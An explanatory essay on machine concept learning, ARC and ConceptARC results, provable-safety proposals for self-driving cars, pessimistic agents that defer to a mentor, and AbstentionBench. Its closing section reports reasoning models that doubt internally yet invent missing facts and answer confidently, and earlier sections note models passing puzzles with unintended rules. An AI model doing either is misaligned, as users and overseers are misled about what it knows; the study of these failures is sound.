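The psychologist Susan Carey agrees with Fodor that children start with some innate concepts. *Précis of The Origin of Concepts* (Carey, 2011) lists objects, agents and number. Part of her evidence is that infants' expectations about solid objects appear at the same age for barriers and containers, even though two-month-olds have seen things disappear behind barriers thousands of times and have rarely seen one put into a container. If infants learned from experience alone, these expectations would probably appear at different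 ages. But Carey thinks people can also acquire new building blocks. For example, modern chemistry defines gold as the element with atomic number 79, and no infant has the concept of an atomic number.

She calls the process that creates new building blocks Quinian bootstrapping, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. The learner starts with a symbol that has no meaning yet, learns how it relates to other symbols, and later connects it to things in the world. In an example adapted from *The effects of testing the relationships among relational concepts*, a statistics student can learn that a lower "alpha" goes with a higher "critical value" before understanding either term.

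Number words are Carey's main case. Small children recite "one, two, three, four" as a meaningless list. According to *How to grow a self*, they start to understand "one" between about 24 and 30 months. "Two" and "three" come later. Eventually they notice that moving to the next word in the list corresponds to adding one object, which gives every later word a meaning at once.

A follower of Fodor can object that a child who notices this must already have had the idea of "one more". Carey (2014), replying to the philosopher Georges Rey, treats the matter as partly empirical. If some processes create new primitive concepts without logically combining old ones, researchers can investigate whether a given concept arose that way.

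Carey's account suggests that a machine should be able to create a new symbol while it is operating, record how the unknown thing relates to things it knows, and fill in the meaning later. Uber's label "other" at Tempe was an almost empty symbol, but the software could infer from it only that the object would stay where it was. A better system that had no concept of a hose might store "thing 17: lies across the road near fire engines; other drivers stop before it", which is enough to make a car wait.

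Carey thinks that bootstrapping needs explicit external symbols, such as words or mathematical notation, so she does not attribute it to babies. A language model has plenty of these symbols, which makes it a more promising candidate for bootstrapping than a car's perception network, which has none.

### One puzzle and several rules

In the 1960s the computer scientist Mikhail Bongard devised puzzles in which the solver sees two groups of drawings and must say what distinguishes them. The answer might be that the shapes are large in one group and small in the other. François Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), from 2019, uses coloured grids instead. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, and the answer counts only if every cell is right. Chollet built the puzzles on concepts much like those on Carey's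 list, such as objects, number and simple geometry.

A hypothetical grid has four coloured shapes, one above another. In the "after" grid, the top and bottom shapes are gone. This table gives invented sizes for one example and for the test grid.

| Shape | Example: size in cells | Example: result | Test: size in cells | Test, if the rule is "remove the top and bottom shapes" | Test, if the rule is "remove the two smallest shapes" |
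|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 3 | Removed | 9 | Removed | Kept |
| Upper middle | 6 | Kept | 4 | Kept | Removed |
| Lower middle | 8 | Kept | 5 | Kept | Removed |
| Bottom | 4 | Removed | 7 | Removed | Kept |

Both rules fit the example perfectly, and they give opposite answers on the test.

*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) compares the rules that people and AI models gave for a real puzzle of this type. One person wrote that the top and bottom objects should be removed, and Claude Sonnet 4 gave an equivalent rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the number that encoded each shape's colour, and remove the first two. This fitted all the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. OpenAI's o3 removed every shape of the smallest size, a rule that did not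 fit all the examples.

Gemini could use colour in this way because the models received the grids as tables of digits from 0 to 9, each standing for a colour. A person looking at the picture would be unlikely to think of red as larger than blue.

### Right answers from unintended rules

The puzzle comes from ConceptARC, a simpler relative of ARC introduced in *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023). It has 30 test grids for each of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". The puzzles are meant to be easy for people. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) reports that people solved 91% of them, while the program that had won an earlier ARC competition solved 52% and GPT-4 solved 25%.

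By 2025 the best models had caught up, and Beger and colleagues tested whether these models were using the intended concepts. They asked three models for a written rule as well as an answer for each of the 480 test grids. Team members then sorted the rules into those that captured the intended concept, those that fitted the examples in some other way, and those that did not fit the examples. They compared these rules with ones that people had written for the 2023 benchmark. The model scores below are from runs in which the models could also write and run Python code.

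| Solver | Correct answers, grids as text | Correct answers, grids as images | Share of correct answers with an unintended or incorrect rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 29.2% | About 27% (text) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 5.8% | About 27% (text) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 6.9% | About 19% (text) |
| People | Not tested | 73% | About 7% (images) |

The human score is lower than in 2023, probably because it counts only first attempts. o3 was more accurate than people, but only about 55% of its answers (0.73 × 75.6%) were both correct and free of an unintended or incorrect rule.

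The comparison with people is less certain than the table suggests. For about 19% of people's correct answers, the rule was missing or too unclear to classify. If none of those answers relied on the intended concept, which is unlikely, the human figure would be 26%, about the same as o3's. Leaving those answers out gives about 9%. A written rule might also misrepresent how a model reached its answer, but the rule and the answer agreed in over 90% of the cases the team checked.

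With images, accuracy instead understates how often the models find the intended rule. o3 stated the rule for 40% of the test grids but produced a correct answer for only 29%. Gemini stated it for 23.5% and answered 5.8% correctly. The models often misjudged the size of the grid, so they had the concept but could not apply it to what they saw. Beger and colleagues note that studies of Bongard problems have also found vision to be a bigger obstacle than reasoning.

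Unintended rules are a particular problem for safety because an accuracy test cannot reveal them. A car that has learned to stay out of lanes behind orange cones will pass every test that uses orange cones, but it may fail when a road crew uses barrels instead. Testers would find the difference earlier if they asked the system to state its rule and then tested cases in which that rule and the intended one disagree.

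### Ten test grids for each puzzle

Testing a rule repeatedly can reveal that it is only partial. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles for the same 16 concepts, each with three examples and ten test grids. No model could have trained on these puzzles, whereas training on the older ones might explain high scores there. The researchers tested only models with publicly downloadable weights, so the results don't cover the strongest commercial models.

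The best of them, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.5% of the test grids. It solved all ten grids for 23% of the puzzles and none for 7%. If it had an independent 63.5% chance on every grid, it would solve all ten for about 1% of the puzzles and none for almost none of them. On the remaining 70% it got some grids right and others wrong, as one would expect from a nearly correct rule or a correct rule applied inconsistently. The model did best on "center", at 83%, and worst on "count", "same and different" and "order", at 33% to 40%.

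The researchers trained a much smaller network from scratch on the puzzles. With three examples per puzzle, it solved 18% of the test grids. With 24, it solved 77%, more than any of the large models solved with three. Even a modest system can therefore acquire these concepts from enough examples, but there is usually only one example of an unforeseen hazard.

Mondorf and colleagues also compared the models' internal representations of two puzzles that required the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, and one that required a different operation. In the middle layers of Qwen3.5-27B, the matching pair had the more similar representations 73% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Most of this effect remained when the researchers compared only puzzles that looked alike, so the model seems to represent operations in a general way. They have not established that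 it uses these representations to find its answers.

### Scores at the end of 2026

The strongest models now score near the maximum on ARC-AGI-1 (the original ARC) and its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, so it has to discover both by acting. The following scores come from the results table of ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, and from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

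| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | ARC-AGI-3, keeping its reasoning between moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 98.5% | 91.3% | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Small systems have improved as well. In ARC Prize's annual competition, programs have to run offline on limited hardware. The best score on ARC-AGI-2 was 24% in 2025, at $0.20 per puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). A year later, the best score was 91%.

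The last two columns of the table differ only in what the model can remember. In the standard setup, it carries forward only the notes it writes. In the other, it also keeps its earlier reasoning, which it condenses when it gets too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the company's surprise in July, when a model that had solved an old open problem in mathematics did badly at simple games. It did badly largely because it kept losing its earlier reasoning. Uber's software had a similar problem at Tempe, where it discarded an object's history whenever the object's label changed.

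How the models play is more informative than their scores. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state of play. On 96% of the levels, it needed fewer actions than the median person. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes competition agents that work similarly. They test a guess about the rules with a few moves, then record confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files. Their weights do not change during a game. This looks much like Carey's bootstrapping with external symbols, though Fodor would say that the agents only combine concepts they already had.

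Mathematical results from 2026 support the same conclusion. Faisal lists a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. Long proofs generally require someone to devise intermediate ideas, so it is hard to believe that systems capable of such work can never form a concept they were not given. ARC Prize still sees a gap, and plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 with tasks that require new ideas rather than the application of known ones.

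### What a puzzle provides and a road does not

The claim that concept learning "remains hard" for machines is now wrong as a statement about what they can do at all, though it was fair in 2023, when GPT-4 solved a quarter of ConceptARC. It may still be right about a car when it meets something unforeseen, because a machine solving a puzzle has several kinds of help that a car on the road does not.

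The solver of a puzzle knows that there is a rule to find, and someone who already has the concept has chosen the examples, so much of the work of learning the concept is done before the solver starts. Nobody sorts a car's experience into examples like this. A police traffic break looks like slow traffic, and nothing in the scene links it to another one the fleet met three weeks ago. ARC-AGI-3 gives less help, because the player has to find the goal, but the player still knows that it is in an unfamiliar game.

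Single examples are also ambiguous. In a case Summers Stay discusses, a boy hits a baseball through a window and his mother tells him not to do that again. She could mean that he should never use a bat, never play near the house or never hit a ball towards that window. The boy picks the right meaning because he knows that people get upset when their possessions break. A language model has learned enough from text to make the same inference, but a network trained only to label objects on roads has not.

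A car would also have much less time to learn. Frieder's agents had nine hours for the ARC-AGI-3 games, while a car at 30 mph reaches something it notices 60 metres ahead in about four and a half seconds. The vision-language monitors described earlier were either too slow to respond in that time or much less accurate.

Mistakes in a game do little harm. An agent can test what a blue tile does by stepping on it, and a wrong guess only wastes a move. A self-driving car cannot safely drive over a hose to find out whether that matters, so it has to learn from watching, from other drivers' behaviour or from being told.

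Finally, the game shows when a level is complete, and a proof checker shows when a proof is valid, but a car that drives through a closed lane without hitting anyone may get no sign that it did something wrong.

A more relevant test would show a model many hours of ordinary driving video in which an unfamiliar practice occurs three times, without telling the model about it. Researchers would then check whether the model handled the fourth occurrence differently. None of the ARC tests does this, so high scores on them neither establish nor rule out this ability.

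Some of these difficulties disappear if the learning doesn't have to happen in the car. A large model could go through a fleet's recordings overnight, propose a concept that links several odd events and suggest scenes in which to test it. Speed would hardly matter, and a wrong guess would waste an engineer's time. The cars would still need a safe response to the first few occurrences, and a person or a system would have to save the recordings.

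### Do learned systems need explicit knowledge?

The computer scientist Joseph Sifakis argues in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) that better learning will not be enough. He says autonomous machines need structured, symbolic knowledge in a long-term memory, and that connecting it reliably to raw sensor data is a central unsolved problem. He calls it a technically unfounded gamble to hope that reasoning will emerge from larger models and more data. He also thinks a learned model that predicts what will happen next is not enough, because predicting outcomes does not determine which ones are acceptable or how to weigh conflicting goals.

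The 2026 results weaken part of this. GPT-6 Astra wrote explicit rules for games it had never seen, even though no engineer had designed a symbolic memory for them. So a learned system can produce structured knowledge when a task requires it. But the games supply clean grids, whereas Sifakis is concerned with the step from sensor data to symbols. Beger and colleagues found in 2025 that models were weak at this step, stating the right rule but misreading the picture. Newer models may well be better at it, but the scores in the table above do not measure how much.

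His point about reliability is harder to answer. He writes that safety-critical systems need failure rates of around 10⁻⁸ per hour, and that AI components alone cannot currently guarantee this. As with airliners, testing alone cannot show that a system meets such a target. For example, a model that solved 1,000 puzzles without a mistake could still have an error rate of 0.3%.

An explicit rule partly avoids this problem, because engineers can examine it without waiting for failures. If a system writes "do not cross objects that lie across the road near fire engines", they can look for exceptions, test the rule in simulation and correct it. When a change is spread over billions of weights, they can do little except run more tests. Even a correct rule protects the fire crew only if the car detects that something is lying across the road.

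## Proofs of safety and agents that ask a mentor: guarantees inside a model

Testing alone cannot show that a system fails less than once in 100 million hours, but a proof can cover every case that meets its assumptions, including untested ones. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes securing powerful AI systems with such proofs. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that can, in theory, avoid catastrophes that its designers never described to it. Both guarantees hold only if the real world is among the possible worlds included in the mathematical model.

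### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues' approach adds three parts to an AI system. A world model describes mathematically what the system's actions can lead to. A safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier either proves that the system meets the specification in the modelled world or gives a reliable upper limit on the probability that it fails to.

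Some specifications can be proved without a model of the world. "Never command the brakes and the accelerator at the same time" concerns only the program's output, so it can hold whatever the world is like. But proving "Never hit a pedestrian" requires a model of the brakes, the road and how people move, because it concerns an outcome in the world.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade versions of each part by how much safety they would provide.

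| Part | A weak version | A strong version |
|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A model that engineers have proved to be a sound simplification of the laws of physics |
| Specification | The impressions of a panel of judges | A complete account of everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier | Improvised tests | A proof short enough for people to read and check |

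The world model can allow a set of behaviours instead of predicting exactly what people will do, but the verifier must then cover all of them. If the model lets a pedestrian move in any direction at up to 3 metres per second, the proof covers people who turn back, stumble or run for a bus, without anyone having to foresee why. That proof would not have covered the woman in San Francisco whom a Nissan hit at 22 mph (about 10 metres per second) and threw into a robotaxi's lane.

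Engineers could raise the limit on pedestrian speed to 10 m/s. A car at 25 mph that brakes at 7 m/s² takes 1.6 seconds to stop, and in that time a pedestrian could cover 16 metres at the new limit instead of 5. The car would have to slow down for anyone within 16 metres of its path, which on a city street usually means driving very slowly.

Dalrymple and colleagues also show how doubts about the model weaken the guarantee. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε per step, a proof about n steps gives a probability of safety of at least

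(1 − ε)ⁿ.

A car that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 in an hour. With ε at one in a million, the guarantee for that hour is about 96.5%. The real figure would be higher, because a wrong model does not always lead to an accident. But guaranteeing fewer than one failure in a billion hours this way would require an ε of about 1 in 36 trillion. Testing cannot measure a number that small, and nobody has assigned a probability to an unknown unknown.

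Some critics think the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that an AI must be able to plan reliably before it can seriously threaten humanity, so if such an AI is possible, accurate models must be too. That may be true of a scheming superintelligence, but a robotaxi that understands very little can still drag someone along the road. They also argue, more convincingly, that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least lets other people see and challenge them.

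They also want a run-time monitor that looks for signs that the model is wrong, and a trustworthy backup system that can bring the machine to a safe state. In their driving example, the main system obeys a full set of rules in the scenarios engineers have modelled. Outside those scenarios, the backup obeys a smaller set of core rules and assumes less about the surroundings. This is run-time switching again, with a monitor that checks the world model's assumptions. It works only if the evidence against the model arrives in time. If the model treats a charged fire hose as flat debris, the car may see nothing that contradicts this before it reaches the hose.

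### What exists so far

The main attempt to build these parts is Safeguarded AI, a programme of ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The programme's budget is £59 million, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*. Dalrymple, then its director, wrote in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the programme had dropped its plan to develop specialised AI for the task because general models were improving so quickly that they would probably soon be able to do the work.

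The programme now concentrates on tools. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's plan as of May 2026, describes a common language for world models and specifications, a database where many AI agents can store and check proofs, and ways for people to review the results. Much of this relies on certificates, which are hard to find but easy to check. For example, the energy of a pendulum with friction never increases. If engineers find a similar quantity for a power grid and verify that it falls in every disturbed state the model allows, they know the modelled grid will settle down. An AI can search for this certificate, and a small trusted program can check it.

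The first applications are in cybersecurity, starting with a verified firewall. ARIA says it chose this area for reasons of speed and urgency. A good precedent is HACMS, an American military research programme whose verified software withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. Software also suits proofs because engineers designed the processor it runs on, so they already have a fairly complete world model. That model can still omit something, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through physical properties of the hardware that the proofs did not cover.

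Progress on world models of less orderly places is slower. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes formally guaranteed world models as still "challenging to construct". *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that an agent learn a predictive model together with a simpler symbolic version of it, and cites early work that measures the error between the two. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, warns against inferring safety from predictive accuracy alone. A model could be right about 99.99% of road scenes and still not represent hoses.

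AI systems that can write long mathematical proofs should be able to do much of the verifier's work. As Ammann points out, trust then depends mostly on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to examine.

### Manheim, Dietterich and "modulo assumptions"

David Manheim's blog post *Proveably safe self driving cars* uses driving to show that proofs can be useful for physical machines that operate among people. Engineers would first prove that the car's basic software is free of certain faults, such as deadlocks. They would establish the sensors' failure rates by ordinary reliability engineering. A neural network could do the driving, but a small verified program would block any command that broke a formal set of rules.

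Manheim takes these rules from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed at the company Mobileye. RSS defines what a car must do to avoid *causing* accidents. One of its rules, which Manheim quotes, requires the car to be able to stop 50 centimetres short of a pedestrian even if it accelerates throughout its response time. For a speed v, response time ρ, acceleration a and braking b, the car must be at least this far from a stationary pedestrian:

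vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b + 0.5 metres.

At 10 metres per second, with a response time of half a second, an acceleration of 2 m/s² and braking of 6 m/s², that distance comes to 15.8 metres. If ice on the road limits braking to 2 m/s², the algebra is still correct, but the car reaches the pedestrian at almost 9 metres per second, or 20 mph.

A commenter whom Manheim calls Oliver raised slippery roads among other objections. He argued that RSS proves something about an extremely simplified world, and that applying it to real roads is the whole difficulty. The post had said that if everyone followed the rules, cars would "have" accidents only when their sensors were wrong. Manheim changed "have" to "cause" and listed exceptions, including pedestrians who jump into the road, other illegal acts, meteors and lightning.

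Thomas Dietterich, whose familiarity hypothesis came up earlier, objected more fundamentally that "safety in an open world cannot be proved". He wrote that Manheim was following the standard methods of safety engineering, which deal well with known hazards. But a car in the open world also has to detect unfamiliar things, which requires a learned representation that separates them from familiar ones. Dietterich believes that nobody can guarantee such a representation. The car must also predict the movements of toddlers, kangaroos and people on vehicles not yet on the market.

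Manheim agreed with this general claim but said his own was narrower. A car can drive responsibly even though it cannot prevent every accident, just as a proof can rule out certain bugs in a program even though it cannot stop someone from tricking an employee into revealing a password. Dietterich then suggested the name "provable safety modulo assumptions", where "modulo" means roughly "apart from". Researchers could measure progress by how far they shrink the assumptions. Manheim liked the idea and renamed the post *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]*.

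Dietterich is right that nobody can prove a car safe without assuming something about what it will meet. But he goes too far in saying that such a proof requires perfect knowledge of what the system does not know. A rule to keep clear of anything solid works without separating familiar objects from unfamiliar ones, so a proof about it can cover hazards that nobody has named, as long as the car detects that something is there.

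Manheim shows that proofs can eliminate some causes of crashes, such as software that freezes or a planner that drives too fast to stop. But his argument does not support his claim that the finished car would have "provably bounded risk". The bound requires a failure rate for learned perception, which engineers can measure only on the kinds of scenes they have collected.

Manheim points out that RSS requires a car to brake for pedestrians without priority if they entered the road at a safe distance. In the Tempe crash, Uber's car first detected Elaine Herzberg from about 107 metres away, so the rule would have protected her if the car had applied it to a pedestrian in her position. But a verified gate that relied on Uber's software would have received "other, static" or "bicycle, next lane", so it could have followed its rules perfectly and still let the car hit her.

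Dietterich adds that a proof's assumptions can become false after it is finished. If engineers assume that scooters travel at up to 25 mph and a faster kind goes on sale, somebody has to notice. He thinks budget cuts and staff turnover in the team that maintains the system are often a bigger threat than novelty.

### An agent that assumes the worst

Cohen and Hutter start from a different difficulty, that designers cannot define every bad outcome in a complex world and so cannot program an agent to avoid them all. Cohen and Hutter's agent therefore avoids doing things for the first time unless it is very sure of the consequences, and it can ask a mentor, either a person or a trusted program.

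At each step the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It has a collection of world models, each of which gives probabilities for the next observation and reward based on everything that has happened so far. Each model has a weight, the probability that it is true. The weights add up to 1, and the agent updates them by Bayes' rule.

To choose an action, the agent ranks the models by weight and takes them from the top until their combined weight exceeds a number β, such as 0.95. Call this set of plausible models M. For a policy π (a way of acting) and a model ν, let V(π, ν) be the average reward that π would earn if ν were true, with later rewards counting for less. The agent picks the policy with the best worst case, whose value is

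Y = max over π of [min over ν in M of V(π, ν)].

Before acting, the agent decides whether to ask the mentor. It draws one world model and one model of the mentor's behaviour at random, according to their weights, and calculates the value X of the mentor's behaviour in that world. It also draws a random positive number Z. If X > Y + Z, or if Y = 0, the mentor chooses the action instead.

Suppose an agent driving a car towards a hose has only two models, with invented weights. In the first, weighted 97%, the hose is harmless debris. In the second, weighted 3%, the hose is charged, and driving over it ends all reward.

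| Policy | Value if debris | Value if charged | Weighted average | Worst case, β = 0.95 | Worst case, β = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive over the hose | 0.9 | 0 | 0.87 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Turn back | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

An agent that maximises the average drives over the hose. The pessimistic agent with β at 0.95 does too, because the debris model's weight alone exceeds 0.95, so M excludes the other model. With β at 0.99, M includes both models and the agent prefers to turn back.

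The agent may also ask the mentor. If the mentor's behaviour would be worth 0.8 in either world, X exceeds Y by 0.2. If Z is spread evenly between 0 and 2, the agent asks 10% of the time. If the way back were blocked and every remaining option had a worst case of 0, it would always ask. When β is 0.95, it never asks, because it expects to do better than the mentor by driving straight on.

### Why the agent respects precedent

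Let E be any event that a program can recognise within certain limits of time and memory, such as "the car has cut off a fire crew's water". The designers do not have to write that program or even think of the event. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent will never be the first to make E happen, with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − β) / w,

where w is the starting weight of one particular model. That model is a twin of the true one. It makes the same predictions until E happens, after which the reward is 0 forever. If the collection includes the truth and is rich enough, it also includes this twin, which is only slightly more complicated.

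As long as E has never happened, no observation can favour the truth over its twin, so the ratio of their weights stays the same. The models outside M have a combined weight of less than 1 − β, so if the twin's weight is more than that, it must be in M. Any policy that would cause E then has a worst case of 0, so the agent chooses a policy with a better worst case or, if there is none, defers to the mentor.

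This can go wrong if misleading observations push the weight of the truth, and with it the twin's weight, too low. The chance that the weight of the truth ever falls to 1/c of its starting value is at most 1/c. The twin's weight would have to fall from w to 1 − β, so c is w / (1 − β), which gives the formula above.

The required pessimism can be extreme. If the twin starts with a weight of 1 in 100,000, a 95% guarantee requires (1 − β) to be 0.05 / 100,000, so β must be 0.9999995. The agent must then take many strange models seriously. It also treats harmless novelties like dangerous ones. When it reaches a new bridge, it may ask the mentor to cross first. If the reward continues after the mentor crosses, that refutes the model in which crossing the bridge ends everything.

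Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability that the agent will ask the mentor approaches zero, and that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor. In one example it does better, because the mentor flips a coin to choose between a reward of 1 and a reward of ½, while the agent learns to choose the larger one more than half the time. But the proofs give no limit on how long this takes or how many questions the agent asks first.

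### If the truth is not among the models

If none of the agent's models includes the charged hose, the agent drives on whatever the value of β, because more pessimism only makes it consider more of the models it already has. Cohen and Hutter's theorem requires the true world to be in the collection of models. Dalrymple and colleagues' guarantee has a looser version of this condition. Their model may allow more than can really happen, or be wrong with a small known probability, but it must not leave out anything relevant.

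Like the percentages from a classifier with three labels, the agent's weights add up to 1 even when every option is wrong. Suppose two models start with equal weights, and the first gave the latest observations a probability of one in a million while the second gave them one in a billion. Bayes' rule now gives the first model a weight of 99.9%, even though both predicted badly, which suggests that the truth is something else. A monitor of the kind Ammann describes could compare the observations with the models' predictions and raise an alarm. It would have a novelty detector's limits, and would not help if the first surprising observation were the accident itself.

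Cohen and Hutter avoid the problem in theory by letting the collection contain every world model that a computer could in principle run, which is about as large a stock of concepts as a machine could have. But no computer can keep track of all those weights. The agent is practical only when its collection is very simple, and a collection small enough to use may well omit the true world model.

### Hypotheses that leave things open

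Manheim told Dietterich that he supports research on "infra-Bayesian" methods because they address this problem. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who developed them with colleagues, starts from the fact that an agent cannot contain a full description of a world larger than itself. In her approach, a hypothesis can describe some features of the world and leave others open. It is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and the agent maximises its worst-case average over the set.

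For example, a hypothesis might be only that between 0% and 40% of the unidentified objects lying across a road are dangerous to drive over. With the values from the table, driving over one is worth 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 in the worst case, so turning back, which is worth 0.6, is better. If the upper limit were 30%, driving on would be worth at least 0.63 and would be better. Neither choice requires knowing what the objects are or which ones are dangerous.

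This relaxes the condition so that the truth no longer has to match a complete model, but it must still fall within one of the sets. If 60% of such objects are dangerous, the guarantee fails. A set that allows everything always contains the truth, but it gives every action the same terrible worst case, so the agent has no reason to prefer one. Useful hypotheses lie between a complete model and a set that allows everything, and someone or something has to find them. ARIA funded Kosoy's work on the mathematics of learning and safety, and now lists that project as closed.

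### Mentors who also do not know

Plaut and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study how often an agent needs to ask a mentor for help. They measure overall safety by multiplying the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step, because one irreversible mistake is enough to cause a catastrophe. An agent that is 99.99% safe at each of 10,000 steps has a 37% chance of getting through them all. They show that, in general, an agent must either keep asking at a steady rate or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough to learn, both the share of steps at which the agent asks and its extra risk compared with the mentor can shrink towards zero.

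The agent does not need a complete model of the world for this, but it has to be able to apply what it has learned to similar situations. This could fail in a police traffic break. If a weaving patrol car is close to an ordinary slow vehicle by the agent's measure of similarity, the agent will apply the mentor's advice about overtaking when the mentor would have stayed back.

Both proposals also measure the agent against its mentor. Under Cohen and Hutter's theorem, the agent avoids causing an unprecedented event, but the mentor may still cause it. If the mentor also fails to recognise the hose and drives over it, and the reward signal does not reflect the harm to the fire crew, the agent learns that crossing hoses is safe. Avoiding unprecedented events then no longer keeps the agent from crossing one. The remote assistant who told a Waymo car in Austin that a school bus's signals were off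 would have set a precedent of this kind.

Cohen and Hutter also warn that a mentor who is relied on to step in when an agent is about to do something dangerous may not recognise the danger in a long, complicated sequence of actions, even one the mentor would never carry out. Their own design partly avoids this problem because the mentor chooses an action instead of approving the agent's plan. A mentor who is unsure can choose something cautious, such as keeping the car where it is until someone has spoken to the fire crew.

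## Language-model agents: stopping and asking when the task does not fit

A mentor can help only if the agent stops to ask. Stopping should be easy for language-model agents, which use a large language model to carry out tasks by running code, editing files or using websites, because most of their work can wait. Unlike a self-driving car, which may block an ambulance if it pauses, an agent that pauses while working on a spreadsheet usually only delays its user.

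Some work is dangerous to leave half done, though. Suppose an agent is moving a shop's orders to a new database and finds records in a format it doesn't recognise. If it stops there, the orders are split between two databases and staff may ship some of them twice. Database engineers avoid this by grouping steps into a transaction, which either finishes completely or leaves everything as it was, but an email to a customer can't be undone that way. An agent that waits can also miss a deadline, such as midnight on the day an insurance policy expires. Other agents may be waiting for the one that stopped, as the two threads on Deep Space 1 waited for each other, or may build on its unfinished work. So software has stopped safely only when nothing is half done and everyone who depends on the work can see that it has stopped.

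### Concepts without a marked edge

Uber's software at Tempe had four labels, so its engineers could have listed many things it had no label for. But a language model can write sensibly about fire hoses, traffic breaks and police tip lines, and nobody can say exactly where its concepts end. It can nearly always find a plausible reading of a task. Unlike the three-label classifier, it can also reply "I don't know" or "Which folder do you mean?", because any sentence is a possible output. Whether it does depends largely on its training.

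The agent often lacks a fact or a permission, not a concept. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) calls a request underspecified when the request and its context don't determine which actions the user wants. "Delete the old reports" is clear if the folder holds one set of reports from last year, but underspecified if it also holds signed copies from the year before. An agent that looks only at the wording of the request can't tell these two cases apart.

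### AbstentionBench

Abstention means declining to answer or act because the system lacks what it needs to do so correctly. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) measured abstention in 20 language models with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. In one example, a vet has prescribed 5 mg of a drug per kilogram of body weight, and the owner asks how much to give the dog but doesn't state its weight. The dose would be 50 mg for a 10 kg dog and 150 mg for a 30 kg dog, so a model should ask for the weight.

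The researchers reviewed 82 collections of questions, kept 17 and made three more by altering maths and science tests. They made problems unanswerable by deleting everything before the final question. For example, "A baker makes 40 rolls and sells 25. How many are left?" would become "How many are left?" They sorted the collections into six groups, shown here with invented examples.

| Reason to abstain | Example |
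|---|---|
| Nobody knows the answer | What was the first joke ever told? |
| The question assumes something false | Why did Mozart move to Chicago? |
| The answer may have changed since training | Who leads the league this week? |
| The answer depends on personal views | Which city is the nicest to live in? |
| The background lacks a necessary detail | How many are left? |
| The user's intention is unclear | How far is Springfield? |

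Another language model judged whether each response abstained, counting partial answers and responses that pointed out what was missing. Its judgments matched human labels 88% of the time on a sample. The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained.

Recall ranged from almost perfect on one collection of questions with no known answer to almost zero on a collection of medical questions. GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 32B did best on average. Among Meta's Llama models, which ranged from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, size made almost no difference.

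Training for step-by-step reasoning made models worse at abstaining. The researchers compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, with the ordinary models they were built from. Abstention fell by 24% on average, including in maths and science, where reasoning models are strongest. When s1.1 had more time to reason, its accuracy on answerable questions rose, but it abstained no more often on one set of maths problems and less often on another. The models often expressed doubt while reasoning, then made up the missing facts and gave a definite answer.

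*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also reports that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but do not indicate this in their answers. This resembles the failure at Tempe, where the software labelled an object "other" and then responded as if it were harmless.

Two pairs of models are a narrow basis for a general claim about reasoning, and OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results when the researchers varied its reasoning effort. All the models date from early 2025 or before, so the 24% figure shouldn't be applied to GPT-6.2 or Claude Fable 5.2, which may well abstain more reliably. The benchmark also covers only gaps that its designers recognised. The questions with false assumptions come closest to a missing concept, because their terms don't fit the world, but whoever wrote the question about Mozart moving to Chicago had to know that he never did.

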